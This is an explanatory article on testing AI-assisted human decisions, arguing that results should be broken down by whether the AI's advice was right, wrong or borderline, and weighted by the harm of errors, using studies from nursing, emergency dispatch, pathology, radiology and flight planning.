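# Testing AI-assisted decisions by how well the AI performs, not by the average

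## How a good average can hide a severe failure

An AI-assisted decision, also called a human-in-the-loop decision, is one that a person makes after seeing an AI's advice, which they can accept or reject. Doctors make such decisions when software classifies a skin lesion for them, and ambulance dispatchers do so when software flags an emergency call. A common reason for having a person decide, according to *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), is that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically responsible for the outcome.

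When people get advice from an AI, they can make correct decisions more often on average while doing much worse in the few cases where the AI is wrong. Testers will miss this if they only compare how often people decide correctly with and without the AI. To detect it, they have to sort the cases by how well the AI does on each one and look at people's decisions in every group.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a scenario in which a nurse is working the night shift in an understaffed surgical wing. Alarms have been going off for hours, most of them over nothing, and a dashboard rates each patient's vital signs with an early-warning score to help the nurse decide where to go first. One patient is labelled "low risk", so the nurse attends to others. Minutes later that patient's oxygen level plunges. The nurse stabilises the patient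 and only then notices a slow rise in heart rate over several hours that the software had missed. The article is by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University who have also tested nurses with a warning tool of this kind.

Joint performance is how good the nurse's final decisions are with the dashboard. The unaided baseline is how well comparable nurses decide about the same patients without it. Testers need that baseline to judge the dashboard, because if most nurses would have overlooked the creeping heart rate anyway, the label did little harm. The patient in the story is a failing case, one on which the AI's advice is clearly wrong. On successful cases the advice is clearly right, and on struggling cases it is ambiguous or partly right. A stratum (plural strata) is a group of test cases that testers analyse separately from the others.

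Following the AI when it is wrong, as the nurse did, is called over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is called under-reliance. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of this tendency. This is a modest requirement, and whether awareness changes anyone's decisions is an empirical question.

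### Why a test of the AI alone is not enough

The cheapest test is to run the software on old records, without involving the nurse, and report how often its output matched what happened to the patients. A randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency call centre shows what such a test can miss.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) studied software that listens to emergency calls and estimates, second by second, the probability that the caller is describing a cardiac arrest. Across 169,049 calls, which included 1,110 confirmed arrests, the software on its own caught 85.0% of the arrests, while dispatchers caught 77.5%. But the software also raised many more false alarms. Only 17.8% of the calls it flagged were real arrests, compared with 55.8% of the calls that dispatchers identified as arrests.

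In the trial, a random number generator decided whether each alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen or stayed hidden. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when the alert was shown and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when it was hidden. The 2.6-point difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). The alerts did not speed up recognition, which took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the software raised its alert after about 1.4 minutes on average. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen.

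Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, offer two possible reasons. So many false alarms may have made the dispatchers lose confidence in the software, and dispatchers who already recognise nine arrests in ten have little room to improve. (Two of these authors work for Corti, a Danish company that develops such a system.) The trial's design supports the second reason. Blomberg and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but the control group already recognised 90.5% of arrests, which left room for a gain of only nine and a half. The result therefore doesn't prove that the alerts are useless, since establishing a real benefit of two or three points would have needed far more calls. But the dispatchers would have recognised all of these arrests if they had obeyed every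 alert, and they achieved about a quarter of that possible gain, a fraction nobody could have worked out from the software's own score.

The trial's main comparison includes only calls on which the software was right, so it could measure under-reliance on correct alerts but not over-reliance. It did not randomise calls without an alert, so it has no data on the 15% of arrests that the software missed, where a dispatcher used to alerts might take silence as reassurance. Blomberg and colleagues also removed the false alerts after randomisation, and these made up more than four in five of all alerts. They calculated that 2.7% more ambulances would be sent out with lights and sirens if dispatchers obeyed every false alert, but the trial's main result does not show how dispatchers actually reacted to false alerts.

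A newer dispatch trial gives a somewhat better result for staff and software combined. In Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, staff at two Swedish centres chose which of several waiting patients would get the one free ambulance. They sent it to the sickest patient, as measured later by vital signs, in 62.5% of situations unaided and in 68.3% when software marked the patient with the highest risk score. The improvement only just reached statistical significance. Had staff always followed the score, the figure would have been 72.2%. The software also displayed whether its confidence was high or low. Its choice was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, but staff followed it about equally often in both (81.7% and 80.3%).

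An AI can be equally accurate on two tasks, yet people working with it may outperform it on only one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people worked with an AI that was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. Across the 106 experiments they reviewed, people with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23.

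With language models, even the quality of the AI's advice depends on the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave written medical scenarios to three models that newer ones have since replaced. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who consulted them about the same scenarios did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group that mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer.

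Results like these are why people and AI should be tested together, and medical regulators have accepted this in principle. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), guidance from an international forum of device regulators, tells developers to assess the human-AI team "rather than just the device in isolation" and lists over-reliance as a factor to consider. It does not tell them to report successful and failing cases separately, so a manufacturer could follow the guidance and still publish a single average.

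In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that testing AI with human participants should become normal. They concede the main objection, that recruiting people and obtaining ethical approval is far slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, and that differences in people's skill and motivation make the results noisy. They propose testing the AI alone for a first screening, using simulated users while a design is still changing, and reserving real participants for systems close to deployment. This seems sensible, provided that simulated users don't replace real ones in the last stage. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated users, the simulated users did better than the real ones and predicted their results only weakly.

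### What goes into the average

Testing people and AI together is necessary, then. It is not sufficient, because a joint test can still end in one misleading number. The average change is a weighted sum:

*Change in joint accuracy = sum over strata of (share of cases) × (accuracy with AI − unaided accuracy)*

A stratum's share is the fraction of all cases that fall in it, and the shares add up to one. The formula is exact if each case belongs to a single stratum and people decide the same mix of cases with and without the AI.

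Suppose that people working alone are right in 80% of the cases where the AI succeeds and 80% of the cases where it fails. The AI succeeds in 95% of cases and fails in the other 5%, with no struggling cases. With the AI, people are right in 95% of the cases where it succeeds and 30% of the cases where it fails.

| Cases | Share | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy with AI | Change | Contribution to the average |
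|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 95% | 80% | 95% | +15 points | +14.25 points |
| Failing | 5% | 80% | 30% | −50 points | −2.5 points |
| All | 100% | 80% | 91.75% | +11.75 points | +11.75 points |

Someone reporting this test could truthfully say that accuracy rose from 80% to 91.75% without mentioning that, in one case out of twenty, people went from usually right to usually wrong.

A formula from Berger and colleagues helps explain the two changes. They assume that people keep their answer when the AI agrees, so advice matters only in disagreements. Subtracting the unaided accuracy from their formula leaves two terms, a gain and a loss. The gain is the chance that the AI is right, times the chance that the person would have been wrong, times the chance that the person then takes the advice. The loss is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the person would have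 been right, times the chance that the person then gives up the right answer. In the example, people accept three quarters of the corrections they need and give up five eighths of the correct answers that the AI contradicts, so the gain is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.75 and the loss is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.625.

If people would get 80% of answers right on their own, good advice can correct only the other 20%, while bad advice can turn any of the 80% into errors. So the more skilled people are without the AI, the less they can gain when its advice is good and the more they can lose when it is bad.

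The worked example's fall of 50 points assumes people who follow the AI much more readily than those in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. These datasets cover more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from detecting skin cancer to judging news headlines, and the AI was right 77% of the time. The estimates imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points when it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when it was wrong, for an average gain of about three points (0.77 × 5.5 − 0.23 × 5.3). When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, and when it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Compliance varies a good deal between settings, however. In the nurse experiment that Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes, the most misleading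 advice hurt performance more than good advice improved it.

In a study of pathologists, average accuracy made an AI assistant look harmless and perhaps slightly useful, even though its errors made correct diagnoses less likely. Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, had 11 pathologists tell two kinds of liver cancer apart on 80 slides. They judged each slide once with the AI's help and once without, at least two weeks apart. Mean accuracy was 89.8% without help and 91.4% with it, a difference that was not significant. When Kiani and colleagues split the cases by whether the AI was right, they found that its help multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by about 4.3 when it was right and cut them to about a quarter when it was wrong.

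With these odds ratios, a pathologist who is right 90% of the time unaided would be right about 97% of the time with correct advice and about 70% of the time with wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy at every level of experience and case difficulty the researchers examined. This harm barely showed in the average because the AI was right on 84% of the slides.

### Adding the cost of an error

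Accuracy counts every error equally, which makes it the wrong measure for many decisions. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a US standards institute framework that is now under revision, defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. An accuracy figure includes only the probability.

A case at a Nevada hospital illustrates why the harm can be greater in the cases an AI gets wrong. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department when a sepsis alert flashed for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, realised that her kidneys might not cope with the fluid and that it could end up in her lungs, and refused. A doctor stepped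 in and ordered a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. The woman's failing kidneys made the standard response both unsuitable and dangerous. In some tasks, the cases an AI gets wrong may be no more serious than the rest, but with unusual patients an AI is plausibly both more likely to err and more likely to cause serious harm when it does.

Back to the worked example. Let an ordinary error cost 1 unit of harm, and let an error in a failing case cost 50. The expected harm per case is then:

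*Without the AI: 0.95 × 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 50 = 0.69*

*With the AI: 0.95 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.70 × 50 ≈ 1.80*

In the same test, accuracy rises by almost 12 points and harm rises to 2.6 times its former level. In 1,000 cases, unaided people make 190 ordinary errors and 10 severe ones. With the AI, they make about 47 ordinary errors and 35 severe ones. Harm rises because the 25 additional severe errors do more harm than the AI prevents by removing about 142 ordinary ones.

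In this example, the AI prevents 142.5 ordinary errors but adds 25 severe ones, so total harm stays the same if a severe error is 142.5 ÷ 25 = 5.7 times as bad as an ordinary one. The AI reduces expected harm if the ratio is lower and increases it if the ratio is higher. Many people would consider a missed emergency well over 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary check.

The break-even ratio depends heavily on how rare the failures are. If the AI failed in 1% of cases instead of 5%, and people behaved as before, the ratio would rise to about 30. For the AI to break even when a failing-case error is 50 times as bad, it would have to be right in about 99.4% of cases. This is some reason to improve the AI rather than change how people use it, but the figures assume that people would behave the same way with a better AI. They may check an AI less when it is almost always right, and then the 30%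 accuracy in failing cases would fall further.

The figure of 50 is a judgement about consequences and can't be derived from the test data alone. The people who would bear those consequences may set it differently from the people who would save time or money. Rules for weighing such harms belong to the decision on deployment, but a single accuracy figure from testing doesn't provide the information needed to apply them.

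### Rarity, severity and changed judgement

An average can hide three different things, and they call for different remedies.

The rarer a severe failure is, the less it lowers the average. A loss of 50 points in 5% of cases lowers the average by 2.5 points. The same loss in 1% of cases lowers it by half a point, which is too little for an ordinary trial to detect. A test of 100 typical cases would contain only one such case, which is too few to measure the size of the loss reliably. Adding participants only partly helps, because they would all be judging that same case.

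Accuracy would not show how severe the errors are even if failures were common. Testers could know the AI's accuracy on the cases it handles poorly to a tenth of a percentage point and still not know whether an error there means a repeated blood test or a death. Someone has to find out what each error leads to and weight it accordingly, because more accuracy data will not show this.

The third thing is a change in the person's own judgement. Suppose people with the AI are right in 30% of the cases where the AI fails. If they are also right in 30% of those cases without it, the cases are hard and the AI has failed to help. If they are right in 80% without it, the AI's advice has led them to get cases wrong that they would otherwise have got right. A test of the AI alone cannot detect this change, because the AI's error rate is the same in both situations.

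Two tools with the same average accuracy can do different amounts of harm. A second tool might also be right in 95% of cases, but raise people's accuracy to about 92.4% in those cases and leave it at 80% in the rest. Joint accuracy is again 91.75%, so a buyer who compared only average accuracy would rate the two tools equal. But if an error made when the AI is wrong is 50 times as harmful as one made when it is right, the second tool's expected harm is about 0.57 per case. That is lower than without any AI and less than a third of the harm with the first tool.

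*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) offers a theoretical account of how AI advice can change a person's judgement without any laziness or irrationality on her part. A decision maker receives the AI's advice, updates her beliefs, and then decides how much more information to gather by weighing the effort against the benefit. Advice that changes her beliefs a lot can make further checking seem not worth the effort. If the advice is less precise than what she would have learned by checking, her final decisions get worse on average, but she saves enough effort to make the trade reasonable by her own standards. In the nurse's case, a "low risk" label makes it less worthwhile to open the chart and look at the heart rate over the past few hours.

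In the model, better advice can do more harm than poor advice. Up to a point, more informative advice changes people's beliefs more, so they check less, even though the advice is not yet precise enough to replace what they would have found by checking. Advice that revealed the full truth would avoid this problem because there would be nothing left to check. The result is mathematical and shows only that this harm can happen, with no data on how often it does. Still, it gives testers a reason to record what information people look at, with and without the AI, as well as what they decide.

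### When an average is adequate

A single average is a good summary when the AI's effect and the harm from an error are both about the same in every stratum. If people improve by five points in every stratum, the weighted average is five points whatever the mix of cases. If every error also does the same harm, total harm is proportional to the number of errors, so the more accurate system does less harm.

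The same reasoning applies to drug trials. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* describes two equally sized groups of patients who respond to a treatment in exactly opposite ways. The average effect tends towards zero, however large the trial and however good its data. A bigger sample makes the estimate of that average more precise, which doesn't help either group.

When all errors are about equally serious, the average still counts them correctly even if the AI affects decisions differently when it is right than when it is wrong, and that may be all anyone needs. One task in Berger and colleagues' data was to sort beer reviews into positive and negative. Someone with 10,000 reviews to sort has little reason to care which ones are sorted wrongly, and should prefer 91.75% accuracy to 80%. Even then, the AI has to be right as often in the test as it is in ordinary use.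 If the AI in the worked example were right in 77% of cases instead of 95%, and people reacted to it in the same way, the gain of almost 12 points would almost disappear.

In a hospital or a cockpit, the harms are seldom similar. Right and wrong advice are unlikely to have similar effects in almost any setting, because they pull the same person in opposite directions. The effects will be similar mainly when people largely ignore the advice.

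## Sorting the cases by how well the AI performs

To separate the cases where the AI succeeds from those where it fails, testers run it on every candidate case, save exactly what it would show the user, and compare that with the right answer. They do this before any participant sees the cases, because someone who already knows that most nurses misjudged a patient may be quicker to call the AI's advice misleading. The sorting would then partly depend on the participants' decisions, which it is supposed to help explain.

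### Four ways to label the same cases

Suppose a dashboard like the one in the nurse's story shows the probability that a patient will need emergency care within hours and marks anyone at 50% or above as high risk. Testers could label its advice in at least four ways.

The simplest label is right or wrong, depending on whether the score fell on the correct side of 50%. A graded label also records by how many points it did so, with a minus sign if it fell on the wrong side. A label for the type of error distinguishes a missed danger from a false alarm, and can add a near miss, which here means a correct answer within ten points of the threshold. A severity label describes what would happen to the patient if the nurse simply followed the advice. Here are ten invented patients, with far more AI errors than any usable tool would make:

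| Patient | AI's score | What the patient needs | Right or wrong | Graded | Type of error | Harm if the nurse follows the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | Emergency care | Right | +42 | None | None |
| B | 58% | Emergency care | Right | +8 | Near miss | None |
| C | 45% | Emergency care for internal bleeding | Wrong | −5 | Missed danger | Severe |
| D | 6% | Emergency care for failing breathing | Wrong | −44 | Missed danger | Severe |
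| E | 10% | Emergency care for low blood sugar, which the next routine check would catch in time | Wrong | −40 | Missed danger | Mild |
| F | 4% | Routine care | Right | +46 | None | None |
| G | 47% | Routine care | Right | +3 | Near miss | None |
| H | 55% | Routine care | Wrong | −5 | False alarm | Mild |
| I | 95% | Routine care | Wrong | −45 | False alarm | Mild |
| J | 85% | Routine care; emergency fluids would be dangerous | Wrong | −35 | False alarm | Severe |

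The right-or-wrong label groups C with D, although the AI was nearly undecided about C and almost certain about D. The graded label groups C with B, G and H as struggling cases, all within ten points of the threshold. A and F are the successful cases, and D, E, I and J are the failing ones. C and H have the same grade, but only C would come to serious harm. The type of error distinguishes C from H but not D from E. Anyone who assumed that missed dangers are severe and false alarms harmless would misclassify E and also J, who resembles the woman with failing kidneys at the Nevada hospital.

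Recording all four labels makes sense because testers can merge groups later but can't recover a distinction they never recorded. The grade is probably the best basis for the main strata, because a confident wrong score should sway people more than a hesitant one. Testers can then use severity to weigh the errors.

The labels also have to describe what the user sees. If the dashboard shows only "low risk" without the percentage, the nurse gets the same advice about C and D, and C becomes a failing case.

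Types of error need definitions that don't overlap. In *When AI Gets it Wrong*, Alsayed (2026) sorted invented medication cases into three missed dangers, one false alarm and two wrong dosages. But both wrong dosages also fit one of the other types. In one, the AI called an overdose safe, which is a missed danger. In the other, it called a safe dose high, which is a false alarm.

### Borderline cases and cases without an agreed answer

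"Struggling" is the hardest label to define. In the table it means a score within ten points of the threshold, and a band of 40 points would have added E and J. Testers who keep the original scores can change the cutoff and check whether their conclusions still hold. When the AI gives written advice, struggling might mean that it names the right disease but the wrong treatment, or lists the right diagnosis third out of five. Testers should decide what counts as struggling before they start labelling.

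A case is ambiguous when experts are split on the right answer. Even if the AI answers firmly, nobody can then say whether it succeeded or failed. Leaving such cases out makes the test easier than the real job. For some of them, testers can use the patient's later course as the right answer, but this can mislead. If a nurse acts on a correct warning and prevents the emergency, the warning will look like a false alarm in the record. Where neither approach works, testers can put the cases in a separate stratum and measure how far the AI changes people's decisions, without calling the change better or worse.

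*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) grades written medical advice in a way that allows for uncertainty. It uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 1 or omitting one rated 9 is a severe error. Ratings of 2 and 8 indicate moderate harm, and 3 and 7 mild harm. Actions rated 4 to 6 are uncertain and carry no harm label. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors that 24 AI systems made, so testers who checked only what the AI wrote would have missed most of them.

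The physicians agreed on 95.5% of the clearly appropriate and inappropriate actions, but ratings counted as agreement if they were no more than two points apart. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The figure is good evidence that doctors agree on what to do, but weaker evidence that they agree on how harmful it would be not to do it. Wu and colleagues called an error severe only if all three raters did, and otherwise moved it down a level. This prevents a single rater from inflating the severe group, but an omission that two of the three specialists consider severe is classed as moderate. A safety test should probably report results under both a strict and a lenient rule.

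### When another AI does the grading

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so testers often have a second language model grade them against a checklist (a rubric). The automated grader that Wu and colleagues built agreed with physicians slightly better than the physicians agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). That is encouraging, but it measures only whether the grader applies the checklist as a physician would, so errors the checklist doesn't cover can still be missed.

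Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* by planting one clinical error at a time in otherwise unchanged answers and having automated graders score both versions. On all three medical benchmarks, the two versions most often got the same score. The graders did best on HealthBench, where the original beat the flawed version about 60% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Guessing would give 50%. Wrong doses and wrong numerical cut-offs were among the errors the graders caught least well, although clinicians agreed that these could change a patient's care. Clinicians were less sure about some other errors. Pairs of reviewers agreed in only 69% of cases on whether the planted error would change the diagnosis or treatment, so human labels are also noisy.

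Farrow and colleagues then had a model look up each claim in the answers whose scores had not changed. This check caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged something in 55% of the original answers. It could help pick out answers for a clinician to read, but it is too unreliable to assign labels by itself.

A grader can agree well with doctors and still overlook harm. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) examined 551 answers that one AI evaluator, using a physician's protocol, had marked as harmfully incomplete. A second AI grader with a simpler scale found no such harm in 477 of them (86.6%). When two physicians scored 100 answers on the simpler scale, they agreed with the grader at least about as well as with each other. Gringras traces the problem to the scale, which gives a low harm score to any refusal that refers the patient to help they can get. Nobody knows which evaluation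 was closer to the truth, because the stricter evaluator was also a language model. Gringras also wrote the scenarios so that caution and usefulness would conflict, so the share of missed harm may be much lower elsewhere. Still, agreement between doctors and a grader using the same scale doesn't validate the scale. A better check is to plant known errors and count how many the grader catches.

### When the same case gets a different answer

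Language models can give a sound answer to a question on one run and a dangerous answer on the next. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models three times on each of 54 difficult emergency cases between August and December 2025. One patient was a 76-year-old man who seemed to be having a stroke, but his blood pressure differed between his arms. He had a tear in the wall of his aorta, and the drugs that stroke patients often get could have killed him. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the two models with the best average scores, reasoned correctly on two runs and recommended such drugs on the third.

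Of the 34 combinations of case and model that produced any dangerous answer, 31 did so on only one or two of the three runs. GPT-5.1 gave a dangerous answer exactly once in each of 12 cases, so running each case only once would have caught about four of the 12 on average. Even three runs can miss dangerous answers, since a model that gives one on one run in ten will pass all three about 73% of the time (0.9³).

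Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *There is no free benchmark* that test designers must choose whether to count the best, the worst or the average of several outputs. When people will see the advice, it is simpler to label the answer instead of the case. Testers save one answer, label it, and show it to every participant. They still need repeated runs to estimate how often a similar answer would come up in ordinary use.

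Testers can't sort cases in advance if people chat freely with the model, because its answers depend on what participants type, as Bean and colleagues found with members of the public. Testers can only label each conversation afterwards. People who describe their symptoms well will have more of the successful conversations, so comparing successful conversations with failed ones partly means comparing different people.

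### Kinds of case and hidden stratification

Testers can also sort cases by what they have in common, such as a rare disease or an old scanner. They can do this before running the AI, but can sort by its performance only afterwards. The two methods also group cases differently, because the AI will succeed on some cases and fail on others of almost any kind.

Some kinds of case are much harder for an AI than others, and a dataset's labels may not show this. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.87 overall. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapsed lung than to a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1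 is perfect.

A radiologist then looked through its errors and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one. When the model reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% of the time if there wasn't. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. A warning would have been most useful for the patients without a drain, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* describes the same weakness in a closely related model, whose results improved as the share of patients with drains rose.

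Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three methods of finding groups of cases on which a model performs poorly. One is to look through the errors, which can find groups that nobody expected but depends on a person spotting the pattern and may overlook very rare groups. Another is to list the important kinds of case in advance and label them all. This showed that a model that found 98.1% of hip fractures overall found only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The third is to let a clustering algorithm group similar images and then compare error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of patients in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. On X-rays of bones and joints, clustering failed to separate the groups usefully.

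Testers can use such groups to find failing cases. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five open models whether chest X-rays showed particular conditions. Two answered no for all 432 collapsed lungs, often after describing the sign they should have found. Their average accuracies, 52% and 53%, were already close to the 50% expected from guessing. MedGemma is a more useful example because it was the most accurate of the five, at 70%. It missed 62% of collapsed lungs and rarely reported one that wasn't there. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, it found 95% of cases but also reported the condition in 68% of X-rays without it. A tester would therefore look for this model's missed dangers among the collapsed lungs and for its false alarms among X-rays without atelectasis. In mammography, *Subgroup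 evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* links distorted breast tissue to missed abnormalities and breast density to false alarms.

This works only if the test data record which group each case belongs to. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* therefore advises testers to keep details such as which scanner was used and the patient's demographics.

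Testers still need to label cases by how well the AI performs, not only by kind. The X-ray model's AUC of 0.77 means that it ranked an untreated patient with a collapsed lung above a patient without one 77% of the time. If testers counted all untreated patients as failing cases, they would average people's reactions to right and wrong advice, which the test is meant to avoid. Warnings to users, however, have to refer to the kind of case, because a doctor can see that a patient has no drain but can't see that the AI is wrong.

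### Error profiles of language models

Liu and colleagues compared their six language models on three groups of cases: rare diseases, misleading first impressions and harm caused by treatment. They call these groups an error taxonomy, but they assigned each case according to the trap it contained, before any model had answered. The groups therefore sort cases by kind, and a model that fails on a rare disease may have failed for a reason other than the disease's rarity.

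The profiles show differences that the average hides. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar average scores (12.9 and 13.1 out of 15), but on cases with a misleading first impression, 26.4% of GPT-5.1's answers failed, compared with 6.9% of Claude's. A hospital whose patients often arrive with misleading symptoms would have had good reason to prefer Claude.

Liu and colleagues also contrast Gemini 3 Pro with DeepSeek R1. Both failed on 7.6% of answers overall, but Gemini did better on rare diseases (4 failures against 6) and DeepSeek did better on misleading first impressions (5 against 7). This is much weaker evidence, because each difference is only two answers.

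### Strata chosen after seeing the results

Liu and colleagues also divided their cases into easy, medium and hard according to the models' own average scores, and reported how much each model declined from easy to hard. They describe this analysis as "potentially circular". Some decline was certain because cases were classed as hard for their low scores. Chance exaggerates the decline, since a few unlucky answers can move an ordinary case into the hard group, and those same answers then count as evidence that models struggle with hard cases.

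Sorting cases by the AI's advice and then measuring people's decisions avoids this problem, because those decisions play no part in the sorting. The problem returns if testers look at the decisions first and then pick out the cases where people with the AI did badly. Even if the AI had no effect, it would look harmful in some cases by chance. If a group of such cases suggests a real weakness, testers can write down a definition of the group and test it on new cases.

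### AI difficulty and human difficulty

A case that is hard for the AI may be easy for people. In the nurse experiment, according to AI Frontiers, the algorithm struggled with cases that nurses handled easily without it. Testers who label a case "hard" need to say whether it is hard for the AI or for people, because wrong advice does damage only if people would otherwise have been right.

Suppose that out of 100 cases, people working alone get 20 wrong and the AI gets 10 wrong. The table shows the number of cases of each sort if all of the AI's errors fall on cases that people also get wrong, and if none do.

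| AI | People alone | What the advice can do | Cases if the AI's errors all overlap with people's | Cases if none overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirm a good decision | 80 | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | Correct a mistake | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Cause a mistake | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Confirm a mistake or replace it with another | 10 | 0 |

The AI's accuracy is the same in both columns, and so is people's. With full overlap, the AI can correct 10 mistakes and cause none. With no overlap, it can correct 20 and cause 10. Testers can't tell these situations apart unless they label both kinds of difficulty for every case.

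Some evidence suggests that people and AI make different mistakes. Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write treatment plans, some with the help of GPT-5.4. If the physicians had added every recommendation the AI gave them, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' own plans or the AI's.

The balance can also depend on how developers set up the AI. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes how tuning an AI to favour false alarms over missed cases, or the reverse, could offset or reinforce its users' weaknesses. It warns that an AI tuned to cover a weakness may make too many errors where its users are strong, which may lead them to trust it less.

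Testers should label how hard a case is for humans by how well comparable people decide it without the AI. Experts' guesses and the AI's own scores are poor substitutes. Testers also shouldn't use the same unaided decisions both to label the cases and as the baseline. If five unaided nurses all happen to get a tricky case right, it will look easy, and the next five, who use the AI, will probably do worse even if the AI has no effect on them. One solution is to split the unaided participants at random and use one half's decisions to label the cases and the other half's as the baseline.

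## Building a test with enough AI failures in it

After labelling the candidate cases, testers choose which ones to show people. A random sample would contain very few AI failures, so they need an enriched test set, which contains more failures than ordinary use would produce. An experiment with airline pilots shows how much including even one failure can matter.

### The flight-planning experiment

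Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how pilots reroute an aircraft in flight to avoid bad weather. They recruited 30 professional pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program. All three showed the current weather, a one-hour forecast, and the time and fuel each route would need.

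In the sketching version, pilots drew routes on a map and the computer worked out altitudes, fuel and arrival times. The search version added a tool that found the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and precipitation. The automatic version had both tools and displayed a suggested route as soon as the computer detected a problem with the original one. After about 90 minutes of training, every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order.

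| Case | The computer's route | Sketching pilots who went that way | Search pilots | Automatic pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North of a storm, sound | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | North of a storm, clearly quicker | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | East, between two severe storms | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | North of a storm, slightly quicker | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

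Layton and colleagues chose Case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the computer would give poor advice. Thunderstorms reached up to 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The computer treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, so these two could have merged and closed the gap. A western route was safer, but the search tool found it only if the pilot accepted light turbulence and precipitation.

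Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the search group, so they did not accept the computer's eastern route blindly. Several produced the western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end of it, and rejected it. They then accepted the computer's suggestion without asking what would happen if the forecast for that route was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. For this reason Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, because a designer can't learn from it which step in the pilot's reasoning went wrong.

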